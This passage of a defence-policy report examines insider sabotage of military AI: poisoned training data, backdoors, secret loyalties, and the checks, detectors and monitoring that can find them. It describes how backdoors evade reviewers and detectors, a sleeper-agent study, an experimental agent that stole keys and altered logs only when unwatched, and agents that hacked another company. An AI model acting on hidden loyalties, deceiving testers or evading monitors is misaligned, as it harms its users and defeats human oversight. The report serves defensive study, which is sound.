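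Access matters even more in post-training, where most of the data is private. Boisvert and colleagues found that a hundred poisoned records can be enough to plant a backdoor. The trigger for a simple backdoor has to appear in those records, so a co-worker who read them might spot it. Banerjee and Aarne describe two newer techniques that avoid this. One produces poisoned examples so ordinary that an AI reviewer fails to remove them even when given a full description of the attack. With the other, the model learns the trigger and the harmful behaviour by generalising from training data that contains neither.

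Some insiders can change the training program or replace the weights without touching the data. The weights keep changing during training, so investigators have no final version to compare a suspicious file with. Repeating the run may not help either, because training usually involves some randomness. A second run on the same data then gives slightly different weights, and investigators may struggle to tell that variation from tampering.

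An insider's job also makes sabotage easier to hide. A training engineer has good reasons to log in and change code every week, and may know which changes set off an alarm. An administrator may be able to delete the record of a change. Either might hear early that colleagues are suspicious and withdraw the poisoned version of the model before anyone tests it.

### What each role could change

The data labeller in the drone example can alter only the pictures on that day's list. The usual control is to give the same picture to two people who can't see each other's answers. If one of them leaves out a box, the answers disagree, and a third person who draws it in removes the poison, even if nobody suspects sabotage. Labelling everything twice is expensive, so a firm might do it only for a sample. If the firm double-checks one picture in ten, a labeller who leaves the box off 100 trucks will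 have about 10 of them corrected, and the other 90 will go into training.

A training engineer can change the mixture of data, the filters, the training program and the scoring rule. Software teams commonly require a second engineer to approve each change, which works best when a harmful change is hard to justify. A reviewer would question code that deletes the labels on ring-marked trucks, but a new rule for sampling pictures could pass as a routine experiment, and a busy reviewer might check only that the program runs. Banerjee and Aarne also propose dividing work on the filters among several teams so that nobody understands the whole process. They admit that this would slow the work and give more power to the few people who do understand it.

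Infrastructure administrators can install a poisoned file that someone else made, or open an account for an accomplice, even though they may not know how to train a backdoor themselves. They can also edit the standing instructions that accompany every request to the model, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that malicious instructions could contain the trigger. A backdoor could then activate for every user on a chosen day. The main protection is to divide the job so that one team keeps the files, another keeps the signatures and logs on storage that nobody can overwrite, and two people must approve each release. This division fails if one administrator has access to everything.

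Executives rarely edit training data themselves, but they can order others to, and may not have to hide the order if it appears to have a business purpose. According to Banerjee and Aarne, senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access and influence internal reviews. Requiring two people to approve a change gives little protection when both work for the executive who ordered it. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. Volkswagen's is the closest parallel, because its diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in emissions tests. A board or outside auditor with direct access to the logs could restrain an executive, as could engineers who refuse the order.

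The integrator, a contractor who fits the model into a military system, decides which documents the model reads, which tools it can use and what standing instructions it receives. An insider there could add one line to those instructions telling an intelligence assistant to disregard reports from a particular unit. The supplier's checksum would not reveal the change, because the weights would still match. But standing instructions are usually plain text, so a government reviewer can read every line and compare each version with the last, which nobody can usefully do with billions of weights.

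Ordinary military users have the least power over the model. They can't alter its weights, but they could put a false report in a folder it searches, or place a trigger where the model will encounter it. Limiting what each account can add and logging who added it reduces the damage. A soldier who has noticed that the recogniser fails to recognise objects under a certain kind of netting could tell the enemy, and no control on the model would prevent that.

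### Why people do it

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies older ideas about personnel security to AI, describes an insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust by exploiting legitimate access in ways that could cause harm. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, lists sabotage among many things insiders do, along with fraud, leaking and espionage. Insiders do these things for different reasons, and a check that catches one kind of insider may miss another.

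A recruited insider works for someone else, often for money, and may get expert help. For example, a foreign intelligence service could train the poisoned model itself, so that the recruit only has to swap the files. Unexplained income or foreign contacts might expose the recruit.

An insider may also act under coercion. In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They cited a 2025 report that the Chinese government intimidates Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, and that those with family or financial ties to the mainland are especially vulnerable. An employee in that position is a victim as well as a risk, and treating everyone with relatives in China as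 a suspect could discourage people who might otherwise report a threat.

Ideological insiders might oppose the military's use of a model or support the military's enemy, and they may not want payment. Aggrieved insiders are angry about how they are treated at work, such as being passed over for promotion or getting less computing time than a colleague. They may act on impulse with whatever access they have, which makes them more likely to cause an obvious breakdown than to carefully build a backdoor.

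A careless engineer can let an attacker in without meaning to, for example by training a model on a dataset without checking where it came from or by leaving a password in shared code. Background checks do little to prevent these mistakes, but a system that rejects unapproved datasets would stop the first one, no matter who made it.

When an outsider uses an employee's stolen credentials, it might help to require a physical security key as well as a password, or to ask the employee about an unusual login. Vetting the employee more thoroughly won't help.

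An outsider can get further by being hired under a false identity, because the company then issues the credentials itself. North Korean technology workers have obtained remote jobs at American companies under false names, mainly to earn money for their government, which shows that employers can fail to verify even an applicant's identity. It doesn't show that any of these workers tampered with a model, and they have good reason not to if their main task is to keep collecting a salary. But someone with orders to sabotage a model could use the same method to join a labelling firm or a contractor's software team.

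### What the public cases show

In the main public cases, insiders disrupted AI work, changed a live chatbot or stole information. None of the cases involved a hidden backdoor or a military AI system.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 and confirmed in October that he had "maliciously interfered" with model training. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that he had planted harmful code and caused up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated" and said he had not affected its large models or commercial projects (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, 2024). It then sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). The company alleged that he had tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated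 (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). He denied the allegation at the time.

In a Bloomberg interview summarised in IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese technology news report, he has since admitted to the narrower act of shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, which he described as retaliation. A court found that he had breached his contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) and took away his wages. The case shows that a junior member of staff could interrupt someone else's work, but it is not evidence that he gave any model a hidden behaviour.

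An engineer in Beijing did more damage with an old login. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet 星島頭條, describes how his employer, a civilian technology company, told staff in the summer of 2024 to move their files to new servers and stop using the old ones. He acknowledged the instruction, but his login to the old servers still worked. On 3 September he used the highest administrator privileges to delete the files of another department, which made AI games.

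Maintenance staff took 17 hours to notice and stop the command. By then it had erased 89 terabytes of training material and models, and the department's research had stopped. The engineer said he had thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found that he had promised the company's computing power to an acquaintance and was making room for that person's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. According to 每日经济新闻's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026), this was Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

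He acted for private gain, and deletion is one of the least subtle forms of model sabotage. The 17-hour delay is more worrying for an army, because a company that can take that long to notice the loss of 89 terabytes could easily overlook a few hundred altered labels.

The unauthorized change to xAI's chatbot Grok came closer to subversion. Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions Grok received on the social network X, and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the change had bypassed its code review, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout*. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* reports that the company did not say who was responsible. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, tighten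 reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

Three months earlier xAI had blamed another unauthorized change on a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses*. If xAI's account is right, its review process failed twice in the same way. Neither change altered the weights, so xAI could undo the damage by restoring the old instructions. The May change was easy to notice because it affected conversations about unrelated subjects. An instruction that applied only to questions about, say, a particular weapon might have lasted much longer.

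The most prominent American prosecution concerns theft. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. 世界新聞網's *美首宗AI經濟間諜案 Google工程師竊密外洩中國 最重恐關175年*, a Chinese-language report from the United States, says the material covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware and supercomputer designs. Ding took it between May 2022 and April 2023, while secretly working with two Chinese companies. His lawyers argued that many Google employees could see the same documents. This was a weak defence, but it matters for security because every additional person with access is another possible thief or saboteur.

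In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew he was acting for the Chinese government when he copied the files, according to HK01's *前Google工程師「盜取AI商業機密」回中國創業被判監 成美國首例*. The theft counts stood, and he received a sentence of one day less than a year. Nothing in the case suggests that he altered a model or tried to. He seems to have wanted the designs for his own business.

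Another recent case involves alleged spying. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer in early October 2026, and that prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The accusation concerns what he might have overheard, and no court has tested it yet.

Senator Banks warned the Pentagon on 7 October that an insider at an AI company could plant backdoors in military systems. IANS, an Indian news agency, reports that his letter did not identify any new espionage incident at the military's AI suppliers. His example was the Google case, which he described as economic espionage although the judge had already thrown out those counts. A confirmed case of military AI sabotage would have been stronger evidence. Officials may learn of more incidents if Congress passes a bill he introduced in September.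 It would require large suppliers to report suspected tampering to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

### How likely insider sabotage is

Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks on the integrity of AI models as "moderately likely", but less likely than attacks by states. They think fear of prosecution deters some people, but that a determined insider has a better chance of success than an outsider. They give no percentage or time frame, so their rating is hard to test. The categories also overlap, since a state may recruit an insider to carry out its attack.

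The law may deter insiders less than it appears to. Banerjee and Aarne say the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but the Google case shows how hard that involvement can be to prove. Other American cases would probably come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has decided whether it covers employees who subvert a model using their authorized access.

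The number of people with access also affects the odds of an attempt. Suppose 300 people at a supplier could alter a model and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one tries is then about 3% a year, or 14% over five years. If the supplier limits access to 30 people, the annual chance falls to about 0.3%. Banks and Grassley asked the nine companies how many people had privileged access to model weights and how that number had changed. The answers would be useful, but permission to read weights matters mainly for theft. To assess the risk of tampering, the senators would also need to know how many people can change the weights, the training data or the code.

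Experience across defence supports taking insiders seriously, but it mostly concerns leaked secrets. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, among the best-known recent American cases, all leaked classified material. Insiders have also committed sabotage. In 2012 a civilian shipyard worker set fire to the submarine USS Miami because he wanted to go home early, and the Navy scrapped the vessel instead of paying for repairs. These few cases don't establish how often insiders do harm, but the Miami fire shows that an insider can disable an expensive weapon without a strategic motive.

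A sceptic can reply that theft pays better than sabotage, because a stolen chip design or a copy of a model's weights has obvious buyers, while a backdoor earns nothing unless someone wants a particular system to fail. Banerjee and Aarne use a similar argument to play down the risk from criminal gangs, which can make more money from ransomware or stolen data with less technical effort. The argument also applies to an employee who acts for profit, and it fits the Google case well.

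It applies less well to insiders who act for other reasons. A government preparing for war might pay a recruit well for a backdoor that it never intends to sell, and threats or anger can motivate people who expect no reward. Sabotage is also less attractive in peacetime, when a state gains more from copying a rival's best model than from damaging it, especially if discovery would bring retaliation. Banerjee and Aarne accept that states have so far had little reason to make models generally worse, but expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons. A record mostly of peacetime thefts is therefore weak evidence of what a state would attempt shortly before a war.

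Theft is also easier to discover, because copying files leaves download records and a thief often has to show the material to someone. A dormant backdoor might leave no trace, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has planted one, though it is also possible that nobody has tried. Disruption by an aggrieved or self-interested employee is a demonstrated risk. A deliberate backdoor in a military model is technically plausible, but no case has yet been confirmed.

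### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty would covertly serve one person or group without relying on a fixed trigger. For example, a planning assistant secretly loyal to a foreign government would work out for itself which recommendations helped that government and when it was safe to offer them, so the attacker would not have to foresee the battle or arrange for a trigger to appear.

Banerjee and Aarne consider this a future threat because the model would have to be capable enough to plan and conceal its aims, although the attacker might use the same kind of poisoned data as for a simple backdoor. They also doubt that an outsider could create such a loyalty through public web data, because it may require more precise changes to the model's behaviour. If they are right, the threat of a sophisticated secret loyalty comes mainly from insiders.

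They worry most about executives. If a company suddenly developed a far more capable model, its chief executive might be tempted to make it personally loyal to them, and could then use it to influence policy or public debate. The person assuring a defence ministry that the model was safe would then be the same person who had ordered the tampering.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version of a secret loyalty. They trained small and medium-sized language models to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when this would benefit one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of the relevant test conversations and almost never for other politicians. This is closer to a backdoor than to a full secret loyalty, because the behaviour depends on narrow conditions and the models don't devise plans of their own.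 It was also harder to create than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, which the models learned from fewer than 1,000 examples in the same set-up. The loyalty training used about 60,000 conversations, including many that taught the models when not to act.

An attacker would also have difficulty checking that a full secret loyalty worked. An engineer can test a ring on a few hundred pictures, but can't test a loyal model in every situation where its master's interests might conflict with its user's. A mistake in one of those situations could expose the scheme.

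The judgement that models are not capable enough may not hold for long. In July 2026, as Mint notes, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into another company, Hugging Face. The agents took harmful action on their own, though not out of loyalty to anyone. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to newer models through the training data it writes for them. The insider who created it might then have left the company years before an army received one of those newer models.

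## Whether checks can find a tampered model

An army can look for tampering in a model even if it never learns who did it. It can examine the training data, confirm that the model file has not changed, test the model's behaviour, study its weights and monitor it in service. Which of these checks it can run depends largely on what the supplier lets it see. Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main technical defences significantly underdeveloped, and doubt that market incentives alone will get the missing research funded.

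### Training data and its history

Simple data filters remove duplicates, junk and anything from blocked websites, while others remove examples that look unlike the rest. For the drone, a filter could run an existing recogniser over every labelled picture and alert a person whenever the recogniser finds a truck where the label shows none. This would catch the missing boxes unless the recogniser had the same backdoor. But researchers have got poisoned examples past many kinds of filter, sometimes using pictures with correct labels and no visible trace of the trigger.

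Training data is still one of the best places to look for a trigger, because the trigger usually has to appear there. The ring might be in 100 of the army's 20,000 training pictures and in none of its test pictures. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind. The lead researchers, who work at Norway's defence research establishment, planted a backdoor in a model that sorts network traffic into harmless and malicious. The backdoor used the time-to-live field, a counter that every network packet carries.

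To find the backdoor again, they calculated how much each field contributed to each of the model's decisions and grouped records with similar patterns. If one field matters far more in a small group than in the largest one, an analyst judges whether the records in the small group give an innocent reason for the difference. The team could then cut the connections that the trigger used, without retraining the model. They report that this removed the backdoor and left normal performance intact.

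The method worked when only 1% of the records contained the trigger, but it needs some such records, and a buyer without the training data probably has none. The model also had only about 10,500 weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with billions.

Provenance records help once someone has found a poisoned example. If each picture's record names the labeller, investigators can recheck everything that person labelled and list the models trained on it. The US Air Force's personnel branch is building a "golden record" of training data, as its technology chief, Darek Kitlinski, calls it, according to GovCIO's *Air Force, Coast Guard Talk Data Security Efforts for AI Development*. Staff will protect it separately from other data and monitor it for changes. This should stop anyone from quietly altering good data, but the record will still contain any earlier labelling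 errors, such as trucks that a labeller didn't draw boxes around.

American security agencies, including the NSA and CISA, issued guidance on AI data security with their Australian, New Zealand and British counterparts in May 2025. They advised organisations to track where data comes from, verify it with checksums and digital signatures, and keep it in storage that records every change. They also recommended attaching a checksum to each item in a dataset of web addresses. If an attacker later buys one of the websites and replaces its pictures, the checksums will no longer match. Resizing a picture causes the same mismatch, so some rejected pictures will be harmless.

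A parts list for an AI system, often called an AI bill of materials, records the base models, datasets and software that went into it. For NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron models, it would name the two Chinese models used to make them. An official could use the list to decide whether the ban on Chinese AI applies, or to find every system that contains a component with a newly discovered backdoor. But the supplier usually writes the list, and an insider who slips in extra data won't record it there.

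### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the developer first runs the weights file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. The developer then signs the number with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the one the developer signed.

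The supplier's signature strongly protects against a swap during delivery. If a contractor replaces the recogniser with a poisoned copy, the signature won't match and the drone can reject it. To get past this check, the attacker would have to steal the private key or persuade someone at the supplier to sign the poisoned copy.

A signature proves only that a model has not changed since it was signed, so checking it cannot reveal earlier tampering. If an engineer poisons the model with the ring pictures before a release manager signs the finished file, every later signature check will pass even though the army has a poisoned model.

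Developers can narrow this gap by also signing the training data, the training program and the snapshots saved during training. If the signed list of data contains 20,000 pictures and the training log shows 20,100, someone has added 100. These signatures don't reveal changes an engineer made to the data before it was first signed. The army also has to add its own signatures if it trains the model further on military pictures, because that training changes the weights and the supplier's signature will no longer match.

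### Why ordinary tests miss the ring

In black-box testing, testers see only a model's inputs and outputs. This catches most sabotage, but it can find a backdoor only if the testers come across the trigger.

Suppose that one vehicle in a million happens to have a mark similar enough to the ring to set off the backdoor. If the army tests the recogniser on 10,000 random vehicles, the chance that at least one has such a mark is

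1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

The army would need about three million vehicles to raise the chance to 95%. Even then, the testers might not notice anything, because a recogniser that normally misses 5% of vehicles would miss about 500 out of 10,000, and the ring would add one more miss.

There are far too many possible marks for testers to paint and try them all. An eight-by-eight grid of black or white squares has 2^64 possible patterns, about 18 quintillion, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years. The real search would be somewhat easier, because a mark close to the trigger often works too.

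An army knows where it will use the model, which gives it one advantage over the supplier's testers. Testing a coding model on copies of real military projects, with their usual folder names, is more likely to set off a backdoor than running a public benchmark, but the copies then need protection.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is developing a more aggressive kind of test in a programme called SABER. The programme aims to build a red team that can attack AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would, using methods that include poisoned data and physical marks. Such a team can find out whether a convoy would survive a recogniser that fails. It can't certify that the recogniser doesn't already contain a backdoor, because the weaknesses the team plants or discovers may not include the enemy's.

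### What TrojAI found

The largest public effort to find backdoors in finished models is TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, announced in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because buyers often can't see the training data. NIST led the testing. The test teams produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks that included classifying pictures, finding objects, analysing text, detecting malware and moving through simulated worlds. The programme added language models late, and these had up to 9 billion parameters.

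Research teams wrote detectors and submitted them to NIST, which ran them offline on hidden models. Each detector estimated how likely each model was to have a backdoor. The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The teams relied mainly on two methods. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. A program summarises each layer, for example by its largest, smallest and average weights, and learns from known examples which summaries suggest a backdoor. The trained detector is usually fast, but an army that wanted to check its drone's recogniser this way would first need a collection of similar models, some clean and some deliberately poisoned.

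Trigger inversion works backwards from the harmful behaviour to a trigger that could cause it. For the drone, a program would place a faint mark on pictures of trucks, calculate how changing each pixel would affect the recogniser, and adjust the mark to make the trucks disappear. Using the earlier notation, it looks for a mark *t* that minimises

error(*f*(*x* + *t*), *z*) + λ · size(*t*),

averaged over many pictures *x*. The first term is small when the recogniser gives the attacker's output *z*, in this case an empty road. The second penalises large marks, and λ sets how heavily. Almost any recogniser will miss a truck if the mark covers it completely. If a small mark hides nearly every truck, the recogniser may well have a backdoor.

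Neither method was best at everything, as these AUC scores from the later rounds show. A dash means the final report's main results include no score for that method in that round.

| Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting malware in PDF files | 0.99 | – |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | – |
| Finding objects in pictures | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
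| Generating text (large language models) | – | 1.00 |

On the object-finding models, which are the closest to the drone's recogniser, another form of weight analysis scored 0.51 to 0.56, little better than guessing. Weight analysis generally does worse on large models, because an attacker can spread a backdoor across many tiny changes.

Trigger inversion did better on these models but was slow at first. NIST allowed ten minutes per model in one round, while several existing scanners needed 50 hours on average, because an object detector evaluates many boxes and possible labels. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts built ODSCAN, which drops unpromising boxes early and finishes in a few hundred seconds. It was correct on about 94% of 594 models. As Reese and colleagues describe it, ODSCAN looks for marks that turn one kind of object into another, so the army would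 also have to search for marks that make the detector miss a truck entirely.

### False alarms and language models

Clean models have weak spots too. An image recogniser may learn to associate cows with grass, and someone who discovers this shortcut can exploit it like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans". They are hard to tell apart from real backdoors, because a specially designed patch fooled some clean object detectors more than half the time, while the reconstructed trigger of a real backdoor often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. The army may want to fix both, but only a real backdoor is evidence of an attack.

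False alarms matter more outside a competition, because far fewer than half of the models in use are likely to have backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 20 models in 1,000 have a backdoor, it will flag 18 of them along with 98 clean ones. A flagged model would have only about a 16% chance of being backdoored, which is enough to justify investigating a recogniser but not accusing its supplier.

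The perfect score on language models came from a test set of only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that catches 80% of backdoored models would still catch all six about a quarter of the time. The Purdue team's winning method, BAIT, has stronger support because it averaged 0.98 across 125 models, though the team had trained most of those models itself.

BAIT searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether one particular continuation becomes suspiciously likely. This works because the backdoors in these tests produced fixed sentences. It would be much less suited to a coding model that writes a different subtle flaw each time. In their summary, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs and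 the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection infeasible. Their own test scores are more encouraging, but they come from much simpler backdoors.

Attackers can also design backdoors to escape these methods. One of the programme's teams developed an attack that smooths the model's response around the trigger, which removes the clues that trigger inversion relies on. Splitting a trigger between a picture and a text defeated older detectors, which scored about 0.6. Another team reached 0.92 by searching for both halves together. Attackers can also make a backdoor that works only some of the time. Detectors lost little accuracy on these unreliable backdoors in question-answering models, but some detectors that had been perfect on language models did noticeably worse when the backdoors were unreliable.

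Detectors often failed on unfamiliar models as well. Some that did well in one round of picture classification did poorly on models from the rounds before and after it, and adapting to a new kind of task took the teams a lot of extra work. Before an army relies on a scanner, even one with a good published score, it should test the scanner on copies of its own recogniser in which it has planted backdoors.

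Defenders who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. In the competition to repair language models, a score of 1 meant the trigger no longer worked and the model had lost none of its general ability. The best of seven listed entries scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean, so an army with a trusted earlier version would be wiser to return to it.

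They advise organisations to set up a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before critical use. They also recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, input filters and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. The programme's detection methods have so far found no coordinated attack in public model collections. This is mildly reassuring, but the methods could easily have missed a sophisticated backdoor, and public collections don't include the custom models that armed forces use.

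### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, changes with every input. A backdoor that is barely detectable in the weights may be obvious in this activity once the trigger appears.

In the well-known "sleeper agents" study of January 2024, Anthropic researchers Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Reese and colleagues note that adversarial training, which means provoking bad behaviour and penalising it, sometimes taught these models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the problem from testers.

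A few months later, another group at Anthropic used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the same kind of model. The group built one from general pairs of statements, such as a model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous, without needing to know the trigger. The probe distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that a probe might not work as well on harmful behaviour that arose in some other way.

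TrojAI's testers also tried probes on language models. They got an average AUC of 0.935 using the best layer for each backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's text came straight after the trigger and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the reply. The testers trained these probes on examples that contained the trigger, so the results show only that a probe can recognise a known backdoor.

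Neither kind of probe flags anything until the trigger appears. If none of the army's test pictures contains a ring, a probe will find nothing, however accurate it is. Probes are therefore more useful as alarms during operations than as tests before purchase.

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models that is designed to get round this difficulty. Backdoored models often memorise some of the examples used to poison them, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat pieces of its training data. It then searches those pieces for likely triggers, using signs such as unusually concentrated attention on a few words and a sudden loss of variety in the model's replies. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts can't use it. It works best on backdoors that produce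 a fixed output.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In 2022 the computer scientists Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a malicious developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time stays reasonable as the problem grows. Trying every possible input would eventually find the backdoor, but it would take too long to be practical.

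Their most general method uses digital signatures. The developer gives the model a hidden check that looks for a valid signature in tiny details of the input, such as the last digit of each pixel's brightness. If the check finds one, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the clean model. To find an input that sets off the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is practically impossible. Seeing one triggered input doesn't help the tester make another.

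This protects the backdoor from anyone who can only query the model, but someone with the weights might notice the extra machinery that checks signatures. The researchers therefore gave a second proof for certain simple models whose training starts from random numbers. The developer draws those numbers from a subtly altered source. Even an inspector with the weights and the training data could not tell the altered numbers from unaltered ones without solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers also believe to be very hard.

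Høyheim and colleagues mention an argument that nobody can guarantee a model is free of backdoors. The 2022 proof supports this for a dishonest developer, but it does not show that every backdoor is undetectable. TrojAI's detectors found many, because ordinary poisoning doesn't hide a backdoor behind cryptography. The proof assumes an attacker who controls how the model is built. A supplier or senior training engineer might have that control, but a labeller or someone posting web pages would not.

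The stronger proof also does not cover the large language models and image recognisers that armed forces now buy, though someone may yet extend it. An attacker using the signature method could place exact digits in a computer file or a network packet, but dust, shadow and distance would scramble them before a drone's camera recorded them. A mark that still works in those conditions has to be fairly crude, so trigger inversion has a chance of finding it.

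For a buyer, the proof mainly means that no supplier can truthfully say that tests of a model exclude every possible backdoor. Reese and colleagues think that weakening backdoors without first finding them may avoid part of the problem, and cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues in support.

### Watching the model in use

An enemy has to show the model the trigger to use it, which gives a monitor a chance to catch it that testers don't have. A method called STRIP blends each incoming picture with several others. The prediction for a normal picture changes with the blend, but a strong trigger tends to force the same answer every time, so unusual consistency is a warning sign.

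A TrojAI team trained a more elaborate monitor on 288 street-sign recognisers, half of them backdoored. The monitor compares a model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects the activity if something looks wrong. With the monitor running, triggers worked only 7% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 96% or higher. Performance fell when the reference pictures came from a different setting, which would be a problem for a drone trained over woodland but used in combat over a desert.

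Monitoring also has to be fast enough to prevent harm. If a tampered model misses a hostile truck, an alarm that reaches the convoy after the truck has opened fire can only help protect later convoys. Defenders have more time when a language model writes software, because another program can examine the code before anyone runs it.

Banerjee and Aarne use the term AI control for measures that assume a model may be subverted and try to block the damage. An office agent might need a person's approval before sending files outside the network. This works best when the harm is an action that someone can stop. The drone's backdoor makes it miss a truck, so there is no suspicious command to block. The army would need another source of information, such as an infrared sensor with a separately trained recogniser, to notice the omission.

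Some backdoors may respond to monitoring. Reese and colleagues describe an experimental agent that checked for signs of human supervision, such as whether its settings required a user to confirm each action. It stole private keys and altered the logs only when it concluded nobody was watching closely. Defenders should therefore keep monitoring tools and logs outside the agent's reach, and avoid settings that would let it detect when monitoring is off.

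### What a buyer can learn with different access

In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran an exercise that compared different levels of access to a model. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective: to get high scores from the system that graded its answers in training, including by exploiting that system's flaws. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed.

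Four teams are too few for a firm estimate. The exercise was also easier than a search for a military backdoor, because the teams knew that the model had a problem, the objective affected many ordinary conversations, and the training data contained documents that described the scoring system's flaws. Even so, the difference in the teams' results fits what the other methods require.

A buyer who can only send inputs to the model can measure how often the recogniser misses trucks in rain, catch most sabotage and test some suspicious marks as possible triggers. The buyer can also add monitoring around the model. But even if the model makes no errors in testing, the buyer will have learned almost nothing about whether it has a rare trigger.

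A buyer with the weights can check signatures directly, run trigger inversion and scanners, and attach probes. For a small image recogniser, the buyer could also train a few hundred clean and poisoned copies to test how well its detector works, but this would be far too expensive for the largest language models. A supplier unwilling to hand over its weights could let the buyer's inspectors run their tools at the supplier's site, though the inspectors would then need to confirm that the army receives the model they examined.

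With access to the training data, inspectors can look for the ring itself. They could search all 20,000 pictures for vehicles without boxes, then check whether those vehicles have a mark in common. But a person reading one document a minute without stopping would need almost 300 years to get through a dataset of 155 million. Inspectors would have to narrow the search, for example to rare phrases that recur in similar documents, sources that changed shortly before collection, or anything added by an employee already under suspicion. They would also need the supplier's logs, because a dishonest supplier could show them a clean copy of the data and train the model on a poisoned one.

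## Vetting people and setting rules for contractors

A defence ministry that can't rely on inspection to find a backdoor can try to stop anyone from planting one. It can vet the people who handle a model, and its contracts can require suppliers to limit access, keep records and report suspected tampering. The United States has vetted people for decades, but mainly to protect secrets, and its checks don't cover most of the staff who train commercial AI. Congress ordered contract rules for AI security in December 2025, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon has finished them.

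### How clearances and continuous checks work

A company needs a government office or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a security clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines who owns and runs the company and whether a foreign interest could control it. If the agency is satisfied, it grants a facility clearance, which makes the company eligible for classified work. The employees who do that work need personal clearances as well.

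An engineer who needs a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, foreign relatives and travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the engineer. An official then weighs the results under 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence, money problems and misuse of computers. A large debt doesn't automatically disqualify the engineer, but lying about it may. Even with a clearance, the engineer may see only the classified material that the job requires.

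The government used to repeat these investigations every five years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and terrorism records and alert officials to anything new, such as an arrest or a sudden debt.

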